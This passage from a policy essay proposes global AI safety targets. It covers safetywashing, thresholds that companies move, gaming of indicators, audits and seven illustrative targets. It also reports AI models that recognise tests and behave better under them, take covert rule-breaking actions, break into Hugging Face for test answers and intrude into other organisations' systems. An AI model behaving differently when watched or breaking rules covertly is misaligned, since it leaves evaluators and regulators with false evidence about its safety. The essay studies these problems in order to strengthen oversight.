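Even an uncontaminated safety test can measure the wrong thing. *Safetywashing* (2024) compared dozens of models and found that many safety benchmarks correlate highly with general capability and with the computing power used in training. A company could raise its score on these benchmarks just by building a bigger model. If the correlation between a safety score and general capability is 0.8, capability statistically accounts for 64 per cent (0.8²) of the variation in the safety score.

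Greater capability can itself make a model safer. A model that makes fewer mistakes about drug doses is safer for patients, even if the improvement came from general training. Such mistakes are worth measuring, but this improvement should not count as evidence of extra safety work. The paper also warns that a low correlation with capability does not make a benchmark good, since a test that measured nothing meaningful would have a low correlation too. For a target, a safety score is most useful when compared with the scores of equally capable models.

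### Thresholds that move

People can also change an indicator's target without changing the indicator. The Welsh ambulance service missed its target of 75 per cent of responses within eight minutes, then a reduced target of 65 per cent, then one of 60 per cent. The UN did something similar when it left COVID-19 out of its disaster totals.

AI companies set most of their own thresholds, so they can revise a threshold as their models approach it. In May 2025, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for such models so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. A month earlier, OpenAI had removed persuasion from the risks it formally tracked, after rating several of its models "medium" for persuasion.

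Neither change proves bad faith. Companies wrote their first thresholds before anyone had much experience with the tests, and keeping a bad threshold forever would be a mistake. But when a company changes a threshold a week before a release, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is correcting an error or weakening the threshold for convenience. A target could require companies to publish results under both the old and the new threshold for a year, and to apply new thresholds only to models they have not yet tested.

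Regularly tightening a threshold can discourage improvement if the new level depends on past performance. Soviet planners often based next year's quota on this year's output, so factory managers avoided exceeding the plan by much. Bevan and Hood call this a ratchet effect. If regulators raised each AI company's required level of protection to whatever it had achieved the year before, companies would have a reason to hold improvements back. A single standard for all companies avoids this, but companies already above it have less reason to improve.

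### Models that recognise a test

In 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had installed software in its cars that detected emissions tests. The software turned on the full pollution controls during a test and weakened them on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anyone intending it, because its training text includes descriptions of tests and because test scenarios often look artificial.

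In 2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* described the models in its experiments as not powerful enough to manipulate a measure strategically, but said that later ones might be. By July 2026, OpenAI's models were breaking into Hugging Face to find the answers to a test.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues showed models a mix of test transcripts and real conversations and asked how likely each was to be a test. Given one of each, the best model would rank the test higher about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for people and 50 per cent for guessing.

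By February 2026, models' ability to recognise tests had begun to limit safety testing. According to Anthropic's system card (the safety document published with a model) for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety lab Apollo Research tested early versions and saw no egregious misbehaviour. But the model mentioned so often that it might be in a test that Apollo decided not to give a formal assessment, because it thought the results would be weak evidence either way without much more work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published the same month, also noted that models were distinguishing between tests and real use more often.

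There is evidence that AI models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo reported that special training had reduced how often the model o3 took covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent in their tests. But the trained model's output also mentioned being tested more often, and further experiments showed that this awareness made covert actions rarer. Some of the fall may therefore reflect better recognition of tests rather than better behaviour in general.

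The possible error is easy to calculate. If a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and otherwise behaves as it would in real use, then:

Rate in tests = rate in real use × (1 − share of tests recognised)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of real tasks of some kind.

| Share of tests recognised | Misbehaviour in tests | Misbehaviour in real use |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% |
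| 50% | 5% | 10% |
| 80% | 2% | 10% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 10% |

A government with a target of 1 per cent would conclude that the last model had met it. Analysts could correct the figure if they knew what share of tests the model recognised, but they usually know only how often a model writes that it suspects a test. A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and models are getting better at controlling what their written reasoning shows.

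A model can also mistake real life for a test. Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems after the company had told them they were in a simulation. Behaviour that looks harmless in a sealed test environment can do real damage if the environment is actually open.

A model that completes a simulated attack on its own in a dangerous-capability test has shown that it can do so, but one that fails may lack the ability, may have been given poor tools by the testers, or may have held back. Regulators should therefore treat a high score as much stronger evidence than a low one, especially when a low score allows a company to release the model.

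### Protecting an indicator

Noise is the cheapest problem to protect against. If a developer has to register the number of runs in advance and publish their average, it can no longer report only the luckiest of five runs. Averaging the five also cuts the standard deviation of the error from 4 points to about 1.8. The developer has already paid for the runs, so the extra cost is small, but someone has to check that it did not carry out more in secret.

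Hidden and rotating tests protect mainly against contamination. A regulator could give a model old public questions along with new private ones of equal difficulty. If the model scored 85 per cent on the public set and 70 per cent on the private set, about 15 points of the public score would probably be due to familiarity. Good questions take a lot of work. In OpenAI's audit, at least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 problems. Manheim (2020) adds in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* that secrecy becomes less effective as people work out what a test rewards, and that secret rules can seem unfair. Hiding the questions also does little to stop a model from recognising that it is being tested, because it can do so without having seen the test before.

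Testers need evidence from real use to find out whether a model's recognition of tests is distorting its score. Researchers exposed Volkswagen's emissions cheating by measuring exhaust on the road. Auditors could compare an AI model's behaviour in tests with a random sample of its work for customers, though customers would lose some privacy. They could also publish how often the model appeared to recognise each test, and treat a safety score as unreliable when that rate was high or rising.

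Paired indicators help when people can improve a number without improving what it stands for. Bevan and Hamblin support tracking ambulance response times together with how often patients' hearts restart after cardiac arrest. If ambulances appeared to arrive much faster but no more hearts restarted, someone should ask why. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a systematic review, describes a similar check on farms with insurance incentives. Injury claims fell, but injuries causing at least 30 days of disability, which are harder to hide, did not. An AI regulator could pair the time testers need to find a jailbreak with the number of working jailbreaks that users post online. But each additional indicator costs money, and a second one adds little if people can cheat on both in the same way.

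Independent audits have the best record against false reporting. In England's health service, the organisations being rated supplied much of the data. Auditors spot-checked 41 of them and found errors in at least one indicator at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three. Surveys can also serve as an audit. Official figures for 2004–2005 put 96 per cent of emergency patients within a four-hour limit, but only 77 per cent of patients surveyed said they had been. Faulty memory probably does not explain the whole gap. Bevan and Hood point out that the central government had little incentive to look for gaming, because it wanted good results too. An auditor of AI indicators should therefore not report to the ministry that takes credit for meeting the target.

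Random inspection makes auditing affordable. If inspectors check one in ten quarterly reports, chosen at random, a company that falsifies every report for three years has a 72 per cent chance of facing at least one check (1 − 0.9¹²). The company can know these odds without knowing which reports will be checked. But regulators still have to fill the inspection jobs. California's workplace safety regulator had 32 per cent of its posts vacant in 2023–24, according to the California State Auditor, and AI inspectors would need skills that companies pay far more for than regulators do.

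Protected reporting is the best response to the carpenters' silence. The number of reports depends on people's willingness to make them as well as on events, so a regulator should not penalise a company for reporting many near misses. It could instead penalise concealment and late reports, and judge safety from evidence that is harder to hide, such as independent tests and confirmed harm to outsiders. The US workplace safety regulator moved in this direction when it barred companies in its cooperative programmes from rewarding low injury rates, according to GAO. The drawback is that officials will sometimes learn of a failure and be unable to punish it. That is easier to defend for an honest mistake than for recklessness, so the protection needs limits like those in aviation.

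### When a gamed target is still worth having

None of these protections stops gaming completely, but a target can be worth having even if people game it. The inspectors estimated that the largest corrections raised an ambulance service's reported performance by at most 6 per cent, while reported performance had risen by up to 20 per cent since 1999. After a programme of better planning and management, London's service raised the share of the most urgent calls it reached within eight minutes from 40 to 75 per cent.

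Pressure on reputations seems to improve performance, but it also tempts people to cheat. Wales and Scotland had the same eight-minute target without the public ratings, and both stayed below 60 per cent. According to the LSE, hospital waiting times in Scotland improved to match England's after the Scottish government strengthened accountability. In a controlled experiment with 24 hospitals in Wisconsin, those whose results were published made more effort to improve than those that received their results privately or not at all.

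This is a strong argument against abandoning targets altogether, but weaker proof that patients benefited. The 6 per cent covers altered times but not reclassified calls or ambulances moved out of rural areas, and faster arrivals do not by themselves show that more lives were saved. Still, some of the improvement was almost certainly real, because services hired staff, bought vehicles and matched shifts to demand.

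An AI safety target that companies game can still be useful, depending on how governments use the score. A target that led companies to block every jailbreak circulating online would stop many ordinary criminals, even if companies trained specifically for the test and a skilled attacker could still get through. But if a government used the same score to decide whether a company could release a model capable of helping to build a biological weapon, a gamed score could be worse than none, because without it the government might have waited to approve the release.

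## A draft set of global targets for AI, worked through

Companies can distort any single indicator, but distorting several at once is harder when the data come from different people. The seven targets here illustrate what such a set could look like. No government or UN body has proposed them, and all their dates and levels are hypothetical.

### Existing proposals

No one seems to have published a set of numerical global targets for AI safety comparable to Sendai's. Most proposals instead recommend thresholds at which a developer must act.

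*AI risk thresholds*, from the International Center for Future Generations, a European think tank, suggests starting with a limit on training compute and qualitative thresholds, such as whether a model can replicate itself or improve its own code. Experts would later quantify these thresholds where possible. The *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, from IDAIS, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, proposes early-warning thresholds. A developer whose model crossed one would have to convince the scientific community, with a quantitative analysis, that the system was safe. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), from the NYU Center on International Cooperation, calls for governments to negotiate a common framework for evaluating frontier models.

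Aspen Digital's *Making the Most of the Global Digital Compact* comes closest to the way Sendai works. It suggests that the UN's scientific panel on AI regularly publish benchmarks and other measures, and that the Global Dialogue, a new UN forum on AI, set targets for AI development.

Governments would need global targets as well as thresholds. A threshold applies to one model or developer, so the total that a global target covers can rise as new developers enter, even if every developer complies.

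### Seven illustrative targets

| Target and indicator | Baseline | Data source | Verifier | Main way to game it | Do data exist today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Recorded harm:** losses per person from AI-enabled fraud and ransomware, in a fixed group of countries | Average of 2026–2028 | Police, banks and insurers | National statistics offices | Attribute fewer losses to AI | In part, but with no common rule on AI's role |
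| **Near-miss reporting:** share of frontier developers that report near misses to a regulator | Share in 2028 | Developers | Regulators, who check random transcripts | Report trivial events and omit serious ones | Very little, mostly voluntary disclosures |
| **Precursors:** near misses, weighted by how few safeguards remained | 2028, rescored whenever the rules change | Near-miss reports and investigations | Independent investigators | Overstate how many safeguards remained | No |
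| **Safeguards:** hours that testers need to jailbreak the least protected frontier model | 2028 models, which each new team of testers also tries | National AI institutes | A second institute, which repeats some tests | Train the model against known testers' methods | For some models |
| **Modelled risk:** yearly chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that costs over $10 billion | 2028, rerun with each new version of the risk model | At least two independent risk models | Scientists with no tie to the developers | Choose optimistic assumptions | Pilot studies of related risks |
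| **National readiness:** countries that fixed most faults from their last drill within a year | Each country's first drill | Drill records | Observers from other countries | Run easy drills | No, only reviews of documents |
| **Support:** countries with little capacity that can get outside experts within a day of an incident | Number in 2028 | Unannounced test requests | The countries that ask for help | Choose countries that need little help | No |

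Recorded harm covers only frequent losses, because we can learn almost nothing about the probability of a catastrophe from a few years without one. The safeguards target uses the least protected model instead of the average because criminals can choose which model to attack.

The support target counts help that has been delivered rather than money that donors have promised. Sendai's Target F, which covers funding and programmes, is one of four targets on which progress is "limited or absent", according to IRDR's *Accelerating the Implementation of the Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction* (2026), a draft from an international research programme on disaster risk. Help with AI is widely needed, since the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) finds that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise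 to assess frontier models.

A set of targets without support for poorer countries would also probably struggle to win their votes. The UN received more than 1,500 written submissions before the first Global Dialogue in July 2026. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

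### Two years with mixed results

Suppose ten companies develop frontier models, and the first two years of results look like this.

| Measure | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded losses per person | $10 | $8 | Down 20% |
| Developers reporting near misses | 5 of 10 | 9 of 10 | Up 80% |
| Weighted precursors, same five developers | 330 | 651 | Up 97% |
| Hours to jailbreak the least protected model | 8 | 3 | Down 63% |
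| Modelled chance of a $10 billion attack | 1.2% | 1.8% | Up 50% |
| Countries that fixed faults from drills | 30 | 45 | Up 50% |
| Countries with rapid outside help | 10 | 18 | Up 80% |

A minister could announce that losses had fallen by a fifth, and a critic could reply that near-miss reports had doubled from 60 to 120. Both statements would be true, but neither figure is enough to judge whether AI has become safer.

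Most of the increase in near-miss reports comes from better reporting. The four developers that began reporting in the second year sent 54 of the 120 reports. The original five sent 66, only 10 per cent more than the year before.

But those five developers' near misses had become more serious. The weights in this table are a judgement about severity, not probabilities.

| Safeguards left | Weight | Events, first year | Events, second year |
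|---|---|---|---|
| Three or more | 1 | 50 | 51 |
| Two | 10 | 8 | 10 |
| One | 100 | 2 | 5 |
| **Weighted total** | | **330** | **651** |

Nearly all of the increase comes from three additional events in which only one safeguard was left. That could be chance. If the underlying rate had not changed, there would be a 23 per cent chance of at least five of these seven events falling in the second year. The size of the increase also depends on the weights. With weights of 1, 3 and 9, the total would rise by 37 per cent instead of 97.

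The amount of AI use matters too. If the five developers' agents ran for three times as many hours in the second year, weighted precursors per hour fell by about a third, so each hour of use became safer even though the total danger to the public rose.

The modelled risk needs a similar check. The modellers first published a figure of 1.0 per cent for the first year. They then added a type of attack they had overlooked, and the revised model gave 1.2 per cent for the same year. The second-year figure of 1.8 per cent is therefore a rise of 50 per cent, not 80. A second team's model puts the risk at 0.4 per cent in the first year and 0.6 per cent in the second. These estimates are a third of the first team's, but they also show a rise of 50 per cent.

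Analysts can then look for the cause. Suppose hacking tests show that the newest models are much more capable. The average time to jailbreak a model has risen from 20 to 30 hours across the ten developers, so most have improved their safeguards. But attackers can use the one model that takes only three hours to jailbreak.

Losses could fall in the same year because banks and hospitals had got better at stopping ordinary attacks. That would be worthwhile, but it might do little against a skilled group with a new method. The loss figures mostly cover common attacks, while the risk models estimate the chance of a rare one, so both can be right. The most reasonable reading is that everyday harm has fallen and a very costly attack has probably become more likely. The government should keep funding the defences and make the developer with the weakest safeguards fix them before it releases another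 model.

If modelled risk had risen while hacking scores, safeguards and precursors stayed the same, analysts should first suspect an error in the risk models.

### What an average would hide

Officials often want a single score. They could count each change as positive if it made people safer and negative if it did not, then take the average:

(20 + 80 − 97 − 63 − 50 + 50 + 80) ÷ 7 ≈ +3%

The government would report slight progress in a year when the weakest safeguards got much worse. It would get the same score if all seven measures had improved by 3 per cent, although that would call for no urgent action.

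The weights are also arbitrary. If officials gave double weight to precursors, safeguards and modelled risk, the same results would produce a score of −19 per cent. An average would let governments offset a dangerous model by sending experts to a few more countries. Publishing the seven results separately prevents both problems, though it is less convenient.

### Which targets should have a number

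France's AI institute advises evaluators with limited resources to start by asking which results would change someone's next decision, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The same question is a good test for a target, as is whether the people responsible for meeting it can control the result.

The target for near-miss reporting should be 100 per cent of frontier developers, because each developer can decide to report and governments can require it. The targets for national readiness and support should also have numbers, such as 100 countries fixing the faults found in their drills by 2032. Any such number would be a political choice, like the halving of disaster deaths that ODI proposed for Sendai.

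The target for recorded harm should at first set only a direction, not an amount. Once countries have several years of records under the same rules, they could agree to cut losses by a specific amount, such as 30 per cent. The target for safeguards should also set only a direction, because five hours of testing in 2028 may be much less demanding than five hours in 2030, when testers have better tools. A regulator could still set a minimum standard for releasing a particular model.

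Governments should monitor precursors and modelled risk without setting a target for either. A target for fewer precursors would penalize developers who report them candidly. A target for modelled risk would reward optimistic assumptions, and the error in the estimates could easily be larger than the change in risk over a year. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) similarly warns that companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below risk thresholds.

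Monitoring should still lead to action. For example, governments could agree that if either measure rose by more than 25 per cent, regulators would have three months to publish an explanation and a plan for responding.

### When a few developers create most of the risk

Sendai's global totals combine reports from well over a hundred countries, so one missing report usually changes them little. Frontier AI is far more concentrated. According to the UN panel's report, the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent. Companies in the two countries develop almost all leading general-purpose models.

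One developer missing from the total can therefore matter more than all those counted in it. In the two-year example, nine of ten developers report near misses. If the tenth is the one whose model takes three hours to jailbreak, the 90 per cent reporting rate leaves out the developer that regulators most need to hear from. Governments should publish both the percentage and the names of the developers that do not report.

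Totals also do little to protect confidentiality when so few companies contribute. If a country has two developers and publishes a combined figure of 30 near misses, a developer that had 12 can work out that its rival had 18. It would be simpler to publish each company's results and withhold only dangerous or private details. Canada's AI institute similarly argues for openness about the aims and methods of evaluations, but would withhold material such as jailbreak techniques and biological or cyber test data.

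Verification depends heavily on developers' cooperation. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) says that safety claims rely "entirely" on evaluations by companies or by assessors they choose. This is a little too strong, because the UK's AISI runs its own tests, but AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, 2026). The Federation's proposed clearinghouse would accredit and fund evaluators, which could make them less dependent on the companies they assess. It would not guarantee them access to unreleased models unless governments also required companies to provide it.

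Rival AI companies could check one another. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models. A rival has the expertise and a motive to find flaws. But tests of public models miss models that companies use only internally, and two rivals might agree to test each other leniently.

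An agreement between the United States and China on near-miss reporting would cover almost all leading developers, so for this target it would achieve more than a treaty among a hundred other countries. AI was on the agenda when Xi Jinping visited the White House in September. Other countries would still need a say, because models they have no power to inspect can harm their hospitals and banks. The most workable arrangement would have every country report harm and readiness, while developers report near misses and give evaluators access to test their safeguards.

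### Who could adopt and check the targets

No existing international body could run the whole set of targets. The UN's scientific panel could define the indicators, and national AI institutes have the best technical skills for checking safeguards, but neither can force a developer to cooperate.

**The UN scientific panel.** The General Assembly established the panel in 2025, with 40 members who serve in a personal capacity. Its mandate is to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive", and its co-chairs declined to recommend policies in the preliminary report of July 2026. According to Tanner and colleagues, they argued that recommendations would politicise the panel's evidence. The panel could still define indicators and publish results while governments chose the targets. Its planned brief on how well governance instruments work would be a natural place to start. The preliminary report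 says that existing instruments "rarely measure real-world effectiveness" and that institutions for independent assessment "remain embryonic". However, the panel's remit lasts only three years, which is too short for a series of yearly results.

**The Global Dialogue on AI Governance** is the forum with the widest membership, but it has not yet agreed on anything measurable. Delegations from 163 countries attended its first session in Geneva in July, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of emerging agreement, none of which includes a numerical target: AI's promise and wider effects, the divides between countries, human rights, and international cooperation.

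The Dialogue is due to meet again in New York in May 2027, when its current mandate ends. Governments could use that session to ask the panel for draft indicators, but they would have to extend the mandate for the Dialogue to review them. The support target may have the best chance of early agreement. In July, the UN Secretary-General promised proposals to help countries build the capacity to deal with AI (United Nations, 2026).

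**The OECD's Hiroshima reporting framework.** The G7, a group of large advanced economies, asked the OECD to monitor how companies apply a voluntary code of conduct for advanced AI. The first round produced 25 public reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. In May 2026 the OECD launched a simpler version of the framework for a wider range of organisations, and more than 50 pledged to use it.

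More reports would not necessarily mean better coverage of frontier risk, because the number could double without one more frontier developer taking part. The organisations that pledged include OpenAI and Microsoft, but also the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school, according to the OECD (2026). The framework's questions cover practices, so the OECD would have to add questions about near misses and test results. The OECD does have a working system for collecting and publishing companies' answers, which makes it a good temporary host for the data. Political support may be weaker than the pledges suggest, since G7 leaders did not mention the process in their summit texts in June.

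**The network of national AI institutes.** The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It dropped "Safety Institutes" from its name in December 2025 and now concentrates on measurement. In July 2026 it completed its first best-practice guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, which covers how to make results comparable and how to get a model to show its full ability. Two institutes would need both to verify the same safeguard score. The network plans to give particular attention to AI agents next.

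China is not a member of the network, which has no authority over companies. The US government's arrangement for pre-release access to models is voluntary and lasts up to 30 days. NIST, the US institute's parent agency, says the institute will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network (NIST, 2026). A Chinese developer might therefore distrust the network's findings. Joint tests with a Chinese institute would help, even if they covered only public models at first.

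**A successor to Sendai.** Governments are expected to begin negotiating a new disaster framework in 2027, according to IRDR. It would reach far more countries than the OECD or the network and could build on reporting systems that disaster agencies already use. But Sendai runs until 2030, which is a long wait given how fast AI is advancing. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of some software tasks that AI can complete doubled every four to seven months. If that pace continued, the length would double another seven to twelve times before the end of 2030.

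Scientists may also find it hard to influence the negotiations. Gill (2026), in *Rejuvenating and strengthening the science–policy interface required to implement the Sendai Framework*, found that the online membership list of UNDRR's global scientific advisory group dated from 2017–2018. About a tenth of participants at the UN's 2025 disaster conference identified as part of the science and technology community, but Gill saw no sign of the advisory group there. Negotiators who want AI indicators should involve the AI panel from the start.

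A new disaster framework would be much better suited to tracking recorded harm and national readiness than jailbreaks or near misses inside companies, because disaster agencies already count losses and run drills. Negotiators could begin by adding one question to the reporting form about whether an AI system contributed to the event, to be answered "yes", "no" or "unknown".
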